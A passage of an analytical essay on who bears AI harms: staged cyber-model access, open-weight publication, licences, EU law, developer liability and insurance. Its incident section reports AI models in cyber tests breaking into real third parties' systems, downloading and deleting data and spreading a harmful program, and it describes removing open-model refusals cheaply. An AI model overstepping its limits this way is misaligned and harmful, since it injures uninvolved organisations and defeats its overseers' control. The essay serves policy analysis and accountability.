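OpenAI has a similar arrangement, called Trusted Access for Cyber. On 30 April, about three weeks after the Mythos announcement, it restricted its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders, according to AppSec Santa. Axios reported in June that OpenAI gave unrestricted cyber capabilities only to parties it had vetted. Both companies therefore check who the user is as well as what she asks. This lets in a careful professional whose request looks dangerous, but it favours people with employers, certificates and registered businesses. A self-taught researcher in a country with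 poor records may be just as trustworthy but find it much harder to prove.

### Harm before any release

An AI model can harm the public even if its developer hasn't released it. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records. It reported its findings in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

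In each case, Anthropic had asked Claude to break into a fictional company and told it that it had no internet access. In fact the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests.

The worst-hit organisation happened to share its name with a fictional target, and Claude got into a database containing several hundred rows of the organisation's data. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, reports that Claude also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In the second case, Claude published a harmful program that ran on fifteen outside systems, including one at a security company. Anthropic believes all fifteen belonged to security firms examining new software. In the third case, Claude entered an unrelated company's application and stopped after concluding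 that the target was real. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems.

None of these organisations had agreed to take part in a test. Anthropic told the first three on 27 July, about three months after the earliest incident. It could reach only two of them at first, and neither had noticed the intrusion. By September it had notified all the affected parties. The people whose records were in the database would normally have to rely on the company that held them to tell them about the intrusion.

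Anthropic says it is helping the companies with repairs, but its July account contains nothing about compensation. Even if nobody misuses the data, a company can spend a lot on investigators, lawyers and staff time after an intrusion. Unless Anthropic or Irregular pays, the companies or their insurers bear those costs. As with the patient in the clinic case, no liability cap limits what the companies could recover, but they would have to prove negligence or another legal wrong. Anthropic has made that somewhat easier by acknowledging that checking the connections beforehand and watching the tests as they ran could have prevented the incidents.

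CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported its own incident that month. The testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. By September, it still believed that proper isolation would have prevented them, but it had concluded that the models had acted recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. This matters to the next company that a test might reach, because fixing one faulty connection doesn't make a reckless model safe. In Anthropic's simulation of the situation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely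 harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about how well the simulation predicts real behaviour.

In one respect, outsiders were less protected during testing than they would have been after release, because the testers had switched off the usual cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do. Anthropic found that Fable 5's filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

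Outsiders also depended entirely on Anthropic to find out what had happened. Its first search covered about 141,000 test runs and missed the January incident. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR, an independent evaluation organisation, investigate for at least eight weeks with wide access to transcripts and staff. This is better than a developer checking itself, although it began only after the harm.

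### What the head start has achieved

Early access has led to some repairs. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. The maintainers had repaired the flaw by the time Anthropic announced it. Everyone who installed the update was safer, whether or not they had access to Mythos.

However, repairs have lagged far behind discoveries. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 patches, according to company figures quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found the low number of patches strange and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details.

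By November, the gap between reported and fixed findings was much wider. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 reported findings, of which Anthropic had marked 217, or 0.57 percent, as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Its count also probably misses some repairs. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives a much higher total of at least 129,000 verified flaws by October. The most likely reason is that partners found many flaws in their own private code, which a public list wouldn't include. They may have repaired thousands of those without telling anyone. Still, 217 is a poor figure for the open-source software that organisations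 outside the programme also use.

Much of the work has fallen on that software's maintainers, many of them volunteers, who have to check each report, write a fix and make sure it breaks nothing else. VulnCheck found about 1,654 duplicates among the findings, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic accepts that checking and patching are now the bottleneck. It has given $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised another $35 million in Claude credits, which help only maintainers who have time to use them.

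Delays in repairing flaws are risky. Anthropic's May update explained that, by convention, finders publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. If maintainers can't keep up, the finder has to choose between revealing an unrepaired flaw to attackers and leaving users unaware of it. So far, attackers seem to have made little use of these discoveries. VulnCheck attributed 442 entries in the main public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic and knew of attacks using only two.

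Calling the launch partners unpaid testers isn't very convincing, although their work teaches Anthropic how people use the model. Anthropic offered up to 100 million dollars in usage credits, or about 2 million for each of the first 50 organisations, and Apple and Google got to repair their products before attackers had similar tools. After the credits, partners were to pay 25 dollars per million tokens (short pieces of text) that they sent to the model and 125 per million that it produced. Those rates were about three times the price of Mythos 5.2 in November, so partners who continued paid heavily for early access. The description fits the maintainers better, because many of them never joined the programme.

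### Evidence of a net reduction in harm

The number of flaws a model finds is a poor measure of how much harm a staged release prevents. Suppose that widely used software contains 10,000 serious flaws, and that each would cause $10,000 in expected losses a year once attackers had a model like Mythos. An immediate release without safeguards would then cause $100 million in expected losses a year.

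Keeping the model from attackers for nine weeks would avoid about 17 million dollars of that. If maintainers repaired 2,000 flaws in the meantime, the repairs would save another 20 million dollars in each following year. If they repaired only 0.57 percent of the flaws, as in VulnCheck's figures, the repairs would save 570,000 dollars a year. Checking 10,000 reports for two hours each, at 50 dollars an hour, would cost 1 million dollars. At the 0.57 percent repair rate, nearly all the benefit would come from the delay, and the first year's savings from repairs wouldn't cover the cost of checking.

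The value of the delay depends on what else attackers can use. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so the head start was going to be short. For some flaws there may have been no head start. When Anthropic examined the Amazon researchers' report on Fable 5, it found that several weaker models, including two from other companies, could identify the same flaws. Those flaws were fairly routine, so the result doesn't show that weaker models could find the hardest ones.

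Better evidence would start with the number of computers running the repaired software, since a patch only protects the computers it is installed on. It would also include the harm to companies whose systems models entered during tests, the time maintainers spent checking false reports, and the legitimate work that filters blocked.

A developer that can't admit every qualified applicant at once could draw lots to test whether early access prevents attacks or only shifts them to others. Comparing attacks on Anthropic's partners with attacks on everyone else wouldn't settle this, because Anthropic chose partners that were unusually important and had to be well secured. Suppose 300 similar hospitals applied and the developer admitted 150 at random. If the admitted hospitals suffered ten fewer successful attacks than expected over the next year and the others suffered no more than expected, early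 access would have reduced the harm. But if the others suffered ten more, attackers would have moved on to the hospitals still waiting.

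## Where does the risk go when model weights are published?

A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can widen access gradually or stop halfway. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy and share them, so any staged access has to come before publication. In August 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, delayed the weights of its model GLM-5.3 by two weeks because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation before Z.ai released the weights for anyone to use. Anthropic waited nine weeks between announcing Mythos Preview and releasing Fable 5, and it could still adjust Fable's filters afterwards.

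### What the developer gives up

A developer that hosts a model can watch for misuse, ban accounts, fix the model for all users at once and withdraw it. Once it publishes the weights, it permanently loses these powers over copies that other people run, as the UK AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* When the US government ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 from foreign nationals, the company could cut off every user. If it had published the weights, it could have cut off only the people using its own servers.

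Suppose the developer of the clinic model discovers that the model confuses two units of insulin. If the developer hosts the model, one repair protects all twenty clinics. If it has published the weights, it can upload a corrected file, but each firm has to notice, test and install the new version. A firm that bought a renamed copy may not realise that the warning applies to its product. If the owners of a quarter of the copies never update them, the repair removes at most 75 percent of the expected loss.

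Developers' lack of control over published weights also protects users from unwanted changes. In the sepsis example from Hopkins and colleagues, a hospital that ran its own copy of the speech model could test an update before switching. AISI lists a base that providers can't change or withdraw as one of the benefits of open weights.

Some control also passes to the hosting companies that rent published models to many firms. These companies can monitor customers and close accounts, but anyone with enough hardware can run a model without them.

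### Whether safeguards survive modification

Published model weights keep only the safeguards trained into them, mainly a tendency to refuse harmful requests. These offer some protection against people who only type requests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave 30 openly malicious hacking requests to GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) reports that the model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 publicly known tricks. But the model never refused any of ten tasks that involved building attacks without an openly malicious purpose.

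CAISI tested the safeguards as Z.ai had published them, and notes that people who run their own copy can get around them however well they perform in such tests. In November 2026 the chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and of the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party put the cost of removing the safeguards from Z.ai's newest open model at a few thousand dollars. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that, by the chairs' figures, spending an estimated $4,400 cut the model's refusal rate for harmful requests from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent.

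Removing dangerous material before training seems to work better than adding safeguards afterward. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after filtering out text that could help someone make biological weapons. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, over ten times as much as safeguards added after training had withstood. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool. They were also much smaller than DeepSeek V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Filtering would probably be harder to apply to hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

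### What the licences ask of users

The MIT licence is one of two standard software licences that cover many open models. It lets anyone use, change and sell the software if they keep the copyright notice. The developer provides the software "as is" and accepts no liability for any claim. DeepSeek uses this licence for V4, and Z.ai uses it for GLM-5.3.

Apache 2.0, which OpenAI chose for its gpt-oss models in 2025, has similar disclaimers but makes an exception where the law imposes liability anyway, for example for deliberate or grossly negligent acts. It also lets people who redistribute the software sell their own warranty, as long as they indemnify the original contributors against claims resulting from it. If a firm adapted gpt-oss and guaranteed its accuracy to clinics, it would have to cover OpenAI for any claim that the guarantee caused.

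Meta asks for more, requiring users under its *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* to indemnify it against any third party's claim related to their use or distribution of the model. The terms for the earlier Llama 3.2 on Meta's site contain a similar promise. Llama users also assume any risks from the model and its outputs, in a clause that ConductAtlas reproduces. If an injured patient won 2 million dollars from Meta over a firm's use of Llama, the firm could therefore owe Meta that amount, even though it downloaded the model for free.

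Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, wrote its own licence for Kimi K3 and extended the "as is" clause to the model's outputs. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes another clause for businesses that sell access to models. If such a business and its affiliates have revenue above 20 million dollars over twelve months, the business needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Moonshot could use that agreement to negotiate safety conditions, but it could equally use it only to collect fees.

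| Model | Licence | Additional obligation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | MIT | None beyond keeping the notice |
| GLM-5.3 | MIT | None beyond keeping the notice |
| gpt-oss | Apache 2.0 | Anyone who sells a warranty must indemnify the contributors |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own | Large model-hosting businesses need a separate agreement |
| Llama 4 | Meta's own | Users must indemnify Meta against third parties' claims |

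In the clinic case, switching from a paid contract to an MIT licence barely changes the software firm's injury risk. The firm loses the chance to recover 60,000 dollars from the developer, which adds 60 dollars a year to its expected loss. Losing the copyright indemnity matters more. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a publisher brings a 2 million dollar claim over the training data, the firm's expected loss rises by another 2,000 dollars a year.

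In return, the firm no longer pays 60,000 dollars a year for access. If servers and maintenance cost 20,000 dollars a year, it saves 40,000 dollars a year and takes on 2,060 dollars of extra risk. The firm comes out ahead on average, though one large claim could still ruin it.

A developer's refusal to pay for users' losses is easy to defend when the developer earns nothing from the model. A university couldn't afford to publish a model if it had to pay for every mistake in every copy. The defence is weaker for a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services. Meta's indemnity, which asks users to cover Meta's own losses, is harder still to defend, because Meta could refuse to pay for users' losses without it.

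### From the download to an injured patient

Suppose a Chinese developer publishes a model, and someone using a pseudonym fine-tunes it (trains it further) on clinical notes. A hosting company runs the new version, a software firm builds an assistant on it, and a patient in Ohio gets the wrong dose. The licences don't bind her, but she has to work out whom to sue.

| Party | Can the patient find it? | Likely defence |
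|---|---|---|
| Developer | Only if someone identifies the model | Others changed the model and chose to use it for doses |
| Fine-tuner | Perhaps not | It gave the model away and never sold it for medical use |
| Hosting company | Yes, once the software firm names it | It only ran the model its customer chose |
| Software firm | Yes, through the clinic | It tested the assistant carefully |

The software firm is the easiest of the four to sue, and it can pass very little of the loss to the companies that supply the model. Databricks hosts Kimi models but makes its customers responsible for complying with the models' terms. NVIDIA offers a trial service for DeepSeek V4-Pro but states that it neither owns nor developed the model, and it makes users responsible for using it legally.

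Finding the original developer can be difficult even for a well-known product. Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot. This became public only after an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The licence for Kimi K2, an older Moonshot model, required some commercially successful products to display the model's name. Such a condition would help an injured person identify the original developer, whereas the copyright notice that the MIT licence requires may be in files she never sees.

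If the patient does identify a Chinese developer, she may struggle to collect, even from a wealthy company like Z.ai, whose market value was 65 billion dollars in July 2026, according to CAISI. Chinese courts have enforced few American judgments, so she would have a much better chance if the company had property in the United States.

Open weights can make it easier for her to prove what caused the error. A hosted model may have changed or disappeared by the time of a trial, but her expert can download both the original and the fine-tuned version and test them on the same questions. Suppose the original gets 1 dose in 1,000 wrong and the fine-tuned version gets 3 wrong. Two of every three errors then come from the fine-tuning, which is evidence that it more likely than not caused hers. But that is evidence against the person who fine-tuned the model, whom she may be unable to find.

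Victims of deliberate misuse are usually worse off. The House chairs describe attacks on several South Korean banks in late September and early October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The banks and their customers can sue the attacker only if the police find out who it was. DeepSeek could argue that a stranger's crime broke the chain of causation. If the attacker ran a private copy of the model, DeepSeek also has no account to close. The attacker may not have needed open weights, though, since DeepSeek also sells access to its models online.

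### When a modifier takes on duties in Europe

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that publishes its model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties and, if it is outside the EU, from appointing a European representative. It loses these exemptions if its model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

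The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 interpret the exemption narrowly. A licence doesn't qualify if it limits use to research, sets a maximum number of users or requires a separate commercial licence for certain uses. Kimi K3's licence would probably be disqualified by its clause on hosting businesses. Llama 4's probably would be too, because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission.

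The guidelines also explain when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. The main test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. A modifier that can't find or estimate the original figure uses a threshold of a third of 10²³ operations instead, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model poses systemic risk. The new provider's duties cover only the modification, so it would document its own changes and training data.

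Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below these thresholds. DeepSeek V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its parameters for each token, and training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens of clinical notes would take 6 × (49 × 10⁹) × 10⁸, or about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is about a thousandth of the lowest threshold, 3.3 × 10²².

Computing power is a poor measure of a modification's danger. The 4,400 dollars in the House chairs' example would rent a leading AI chip for 1,760 hours at 2.50 dollars an hour. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, the chip would perform about 6 × 10²¹ operations in that time, less than a fifth of the lowest threshold. Someone could therefore remove nearly all of a model's refusals without becoming its provider. The Commission calls its threshold indicative and could change it, but a test based on a modification's effects would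 fit the risk better.

Separate rules apply to finished systems. A firm that sells a high-risk system under its own name, or adapts an ordinary model for a high-risk purpose, becomes the provider of that system regardless of how much computing power it used. A clinic assistant that qualifies as a medical device could fall under these rules, although the EU has postponed them. The Act therefore places more duties on the software firm than on the person who fine-tuned the model it uses.

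### The exception for open-source software

The EU's Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software only if someone develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. A student who fine-tunes a model as a hobby and uploads it for free is therefore exempt. If a software firm builds the student's model into a paid assistant, the firm is liable for defects in the model as well as in its own code. Someone harmed by such a defect can still claim against the firm under the directive, but not against the student.

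A free download can still be commercial. Under the directive's recitals, software is supplied commercially if, for example, the supplier charges a price or collects personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security, compatibility or ability to work with other programs. Publishing software in an open repository isn't commercial in itself. DeepSeek distributes V4 through repositories but also sells access to it, so a patient could argue that the free weights promote the paid service. That seems the better reading for a company whose business is AI models, but no court has decided the question. Moonshot would have more trouble using the exception for Kimi K3, because the licence restricts commercial use and, as Willison notes, doesn't describe itself as open source.

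A model published before the directive takes effect in December 2026 arguably stays under the old rules even if someone downloads it in 2027, while a clinic assistant that first goes on sale in 2027 falls under the new ones. For a few years, patients may often have a stronger claim against the firm that built the assistant than against the developer of the model it uses.

### How much risk publication adds

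The added risk of publishing a model is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it. OpenAI tried to estimate this before it published gpt-oss. Its researchers trained a copy to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and hacking, then compared it with other models. The copy did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company didn't rate as highly dangerous. It might have done slightly better than other open models in biology, but it didn't substantially advance what was already available.

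This comparison is reasonable for one model, but it can mislead when several developers use it. Suppose attackers cause 100 million dollars of harm a year, and a new open model would raise that to 130 million. If a rival was going to publish a similar model three months later, the release adds only 7.5 million dollars of harm. But if three developers publish similar models in the same week, each can correctly say that withholding its own would have changed almost nothing, even though the three together add 30 million dollars of harm a year.

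Open models are much more capable than they were in 2025. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks and found that GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI concludes that open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the results don't show how the models would do against a well-protected company.

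CAISI tested models with ExploitBench, which is based on 41 real flaws in part of the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 completed 21 percent of the possible steps towards a working attack, and Mythos Preview completed 57 percent. In a later CAISI evaluation, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent. By September, according to the House chairs, an American developer had reported that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. The developer has a commercial interest in warning about open rivals, but NIST, CAISI's parent agency, also rated the model the most capable open-weight one for cyber tasks so far.

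Mythos Preview already had this level of skill. The new model made it available, without monitoring, to people Anthropic would have rejected, as well as to defenders Anthropic had turned away. Companies still waiting for fixes to software flaws bear most of the added risk, whether or not they have ever used an open model.

### Why American firms adopt Chinese models

The two Republican House chairs investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere for seven months and published their report on 20 November 2026. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) says the chairs found that American companies were choosing Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and effective. Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads from the leading repository over the preceding year.

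The firms give similar reasons. Fortune (2026) reported on 17 July that DoorDash's co-founder Andy Fang had described a Moonshot model as "better quality" at a "cheaper cost". Later that month, Fortune (2026) reported that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase had halved its AI spending by moving more employees to Kimi and GLM models. A million tokens of output cost $50 from Fable, $4.40 from GLM-5.2 and $0.87 from DeepSeek V4-Pro.

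Such prices can exaggerate the saving, because models differ in ability and in how many tokens they need. On hacking tasks that both models solved reliably, AISI spent $15.17 per task with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2, a much smaller gap than the prices alone would imply. It spent $12.50 with the older Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Publishing weights can also protect privacy. Stanford HAI points out that firms can adapt open models while keeping control of their data. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. They handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. The chairs accept that hosting the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China. A clinic could likewise keep patients' records on its own computers, which protects the patients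 as well as the clinic.

Outsiders can also inspect models more freely when the weights are published. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own servers, but it had to reach the American models through their companies' services. Scrutiny matters because some Chinese models produced less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics, according to research the chairs cite. People who use software written with such a model could be hacked without knowing that the model played a part.

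Some firms want to depend less on any one supplier. Startmag's *Why DoorDash, Siemens, and Airbnb Choose Chinese AI* quotes a venture capitalist who says Europe's biggest concern is now the United States, not China. Fable's withdrawal in June gives such firms a practical reason to keep a model that nobody can switch off. Airbnb spreads its risk further, since Qwen is one of 13 models it uses, according to the Lowy Institute.

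The chairs fear that dependence on Chinese models will grow instead. They compare the models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. They add that licences are becoming stricter and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

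Their evidence only partly supports the comparison. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that cost at least 5,000 dollars each to run, or 125,000 dollars in all, and had paid the developers nothing. It estimated that replacing one of them could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses to different models almost immediately. A firm can also keep running a model it has already downloaded even if the developer changes the terms for later versions, although it would miss future improvements and fixes.

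The chairs recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and high-risk uses in critical infrastructure, and building American open models to compete with them. An American replacement might reduce the risk of foreign influence, but under MIT or Apache 2.0 the software firm and its patients would still face the same disclaimers. The chairs also recommend an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product, which would help regardless of where the models came from. The software firm would learn that a warning about insulin doses applied to its renamed copy of a model, and a patient's lawyer could identify the developer.

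## Who pays when the loss exceeds the developer's money and insurance?

An injured person who identifies the developer and wins her case still has to collect the money. A company is judgment-proof if its money and insurance together can't cover the damages it could owe. The software firm in the clinic case might be judgment-proof against a single $2 million claim. A large developer could easily pay that, but perhaps not the damages if attackers used its model to shut down hospitals and power stations in several countries.

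### The judgment-proof problem

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell explains that a company that can't pay for all of a loss has too little reason to prevent it, because its owners lose nothing more once the company is bankrupt.

Suppose a developer has assets of $10 billion, and its model has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. The developer can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is $100 million a year. The other $900 million falls on victims, or on taxpayers if the government compensates them.

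Now suppose a safety programme would cost $200 million a year and halve the chance of disaster. It would prevent $500 million of expected harm, so it is well worth the money. But under strict liability, it would save the developer only $50 million. The developer would run the programme only if it had more than $40 billion to lose.

Negligence works somewhat better in this case. If courts would consider the developer careless for skipping the programme, then running it removes the liability. A developer would run the programme if the $200 million cost were less than 1 percent of its assets, which means it would need more than $20 billion. With $10 billion, it would skip the programme under either rule. Negligence also leaves victims with the whole loss if a careful developer causes a disaster.

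Shavell also found that judgment-proof companies do too much of a risky activity and have little reason to buy insurance. Full insurance would cost this developer at least $1 billion a year, and most of that premium would cover losses it could otherwise leave to victims.

Anthropic is much richer than the developer in this example. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, enough to pay for a $100 billion disaster. But it had also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. If the disaster bankrupted Anthropic and its suppliers claimed that sum in full alongside the victims, $131 billion would cover less than 15 percent of the claims. The victims would probably recover more than that, because suppliers could resell much of the computing capacity and so claim less. The victims might also receive shares in the reorganised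 company.

A successful developer can lose much more than its cash. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* puts OpenAI's valuation at $852 billion. Most of that value depends on future profits, which a disaster could wipe out, so the owners have a strong reason to be careful even if the company couldn't pay its victims. For the largest developers, the judgment-proof problem may therefore do more to leave victims uncompensated than to weaken the incentive to prevent harm. A start-up has less to lose, and a hobbyist who publishes a fine-tuned model may have almost nothing to lose.

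### What developers tell investors

Anthropic's contracts let customers claim little, but the company warned investors that these limits may not hold in the Form S-1 it filed on 26 October 2026 for a stock market listing. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*, reports that Anthropic expects that it may face claims for negligence, defective products and failure to warn, including claims over what autonomous agents do. The company also told investors that the law hasn't settled whether AI systems are products or services, which could affect how much it owes.

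An earlier draft discussed agents in more detail. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) describes possible claims by customers and users over agents that can run for days with deep access to a customer's systems. Anthropic warned in the same draft that its liability caps might not be "enforceable or adequate" for such claims, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*.

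Even an enforceable liability cap can fail to limit a developer's total losses enough. If one failure harmed ten million subscribers who could each recover $120, Anthropic would owe them $1.2 billion. The cap also doesn't bind people who never agreed to it, and they could sue for their full losses.

Anthropic also told investors that nobody knows when an agent's action legally binds the person or organisation that deployed it. Suppose a firm's agent signs a three-year lease on a warehouse the firm doesn't want. The firm owes the rent if the lease is binding; otherwise the landlord loses the rent and may look for someone else to sue. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, rejected the idea that agents "break loose" and suggested that the developers or users who instruct them would be liable. But he also asked whether an innocent user should be responsible for a result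 nobody foresaw, Free Press Journal reports.

Anthropic doubts that insurance would cover a catastrophic loss. Zeballos-Roig, in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, reports that the company told investors its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a broader warning that no single insurer may have the capacity to cover a catastrophe, and that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may not either. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that Anthropic thinks insurers may also lack the expertise.

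These warnings don't show how likely a catastrophe is. Companies list almost every risk they can think of, because shareholders who bought after a warning find it harder to sue for being misled. The warnings therefore move some risk from the company to its new shareholders. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors is better evidence about insurance, because that loss has already happened. The company's insurance didn't fully cover the settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, even though the settlement was only 1.5 percent of the loss in the $100 billion example.

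Critics such as Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, object that Anthropic told the public little about its own risks. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct", according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty, so an injured outsider can't.

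A developer's duty and reputation may still lead it to take precautions that liability alone wouldn't justify. Almazora reports that Anthropic delayed pre-training its next base model for more than a month while it strengthened its defences against theft. Those defences protected the public, but they also protected Anthropic's most valuable property.

OpenAI has told the public less than Anthropic has. It filed for its own listing confidentially in June 2026, so customers can't compare the two companies' warnings. In a prospectus-like document given to prospective investors that March, OpenAI described Microsoft as responsible for "a substantial portion of our financing and compute", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO*. The business site Circlo reports that OpenAI also listed 14 California cases brought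 by ChatGPT users and their relatives.

SpaceX, whose AI business develops Grok, devoted 38 pages of its filing to risk factors, while Anthropic devoted 93 (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic's list may be longer simply because its lawyers were more cautious.

### Why insurers are wary

Many existing insurance policies cover AI risks without mentioning them. According to EconoFact, which publishes economists' explanations of policy questions, these include cyber insurance and general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures someone or damages property. But insurers don't have enough data on past incidents to predict AI losses, and they fear that some could be enormous.

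Insurers also fear that many customers will claim at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 software firms, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $2 million claim in any year. It expects $2 million in claims a year. If the firms' risks are independent, the chance of more than four claims in one year is about 0.4 percent, so $8 million would cover the claims in nearly every year.

If all 1,000 firms use the same model, one bad update could cause every claim on the same day. The insurer's average payout would still be $2 million a year, but it would pay nothing in 999 years out of 1,000 and $2 billion in the remaining year. It would have to hold far more capital and charge customers for holding it.

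Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the insurance broker Aon, said in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* that the industry didn't yet have enough capacity to cover model providers. He said insurers couldn't afford a mistake that became "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

### Exclusions, new policies and self-insurance

Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard generative-AI exclusions to general liability policies. Verisk, which drafts policy wordings for much of the industry, wrote them. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and certain other harms, such as defamation, if they arise from generative AI. A narrower version removes cover only for defamation and similar harms. The exclusions are optional, so two businesses using the same chatbot may have very different protection.

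The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that insure companies against professional mistakes and claims against their directors. It would exclude claims involving any actual or alleged use of AI. In late 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG and Great American had also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. AIG said at the time that it had no plans to use its exclusions.

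An exclusion can leave a business customer without coverage it thought it had. Suppose the clinic software firm's professional policy would have paid the patient's $2 million claim. If the insurer adds an AI exclusion at renewal, the firm has to pay the claim itself, and the patient bears whatever the firm can't pay. A clinic and its insurer could also disagree about what an exclusion means. If a doctor misread a chatbot's summary, the insurer could argue that the injury arose from AI, while the clinic could argue that it arose from the doctor's mistake.

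Other insurers have started to sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that pay for some losses when a model performs worse than expected, and it has since advertised limits of up to $25 million. That is more than enough for the clinic patient's claim, but the policy might not pay it. If the insurer had accepted that the assistant would get 5 percent of answers wrong, and the wrong dose was one of them, the model wouldn't have performed worse than expected. A business customer therefore needs to check whether the policy covers a single serious error or only a general decline in quality.

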